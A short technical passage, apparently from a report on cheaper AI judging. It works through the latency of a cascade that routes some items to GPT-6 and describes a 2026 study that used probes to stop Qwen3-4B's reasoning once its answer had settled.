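If the program takes roughly 0.27 seconds per item and GPT-6 takes 2.10, the cascade averages about 0.9 seconds when 31% of items go to GPT-6. On two new sets of harder pairs, the program sent 74%, which would raise the average to about 1.8 seconds. The cascade still matched GPT-6's accuracy on those sets, but it saved only a quarter of the cost.

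Software can also cut a model's reasoning short once its answer has settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used small classifiers, called probes, to predict when the answer had settled. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, stopping Qwen3-4B early saved about 500 tokens and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. At 100 tokens per second, that would save five seconds. Judges might need their later reasoning more than these models did, for instance to catch a double penalty, so a developer would need to compare the shortened judge's scores with human grades before relying on it.
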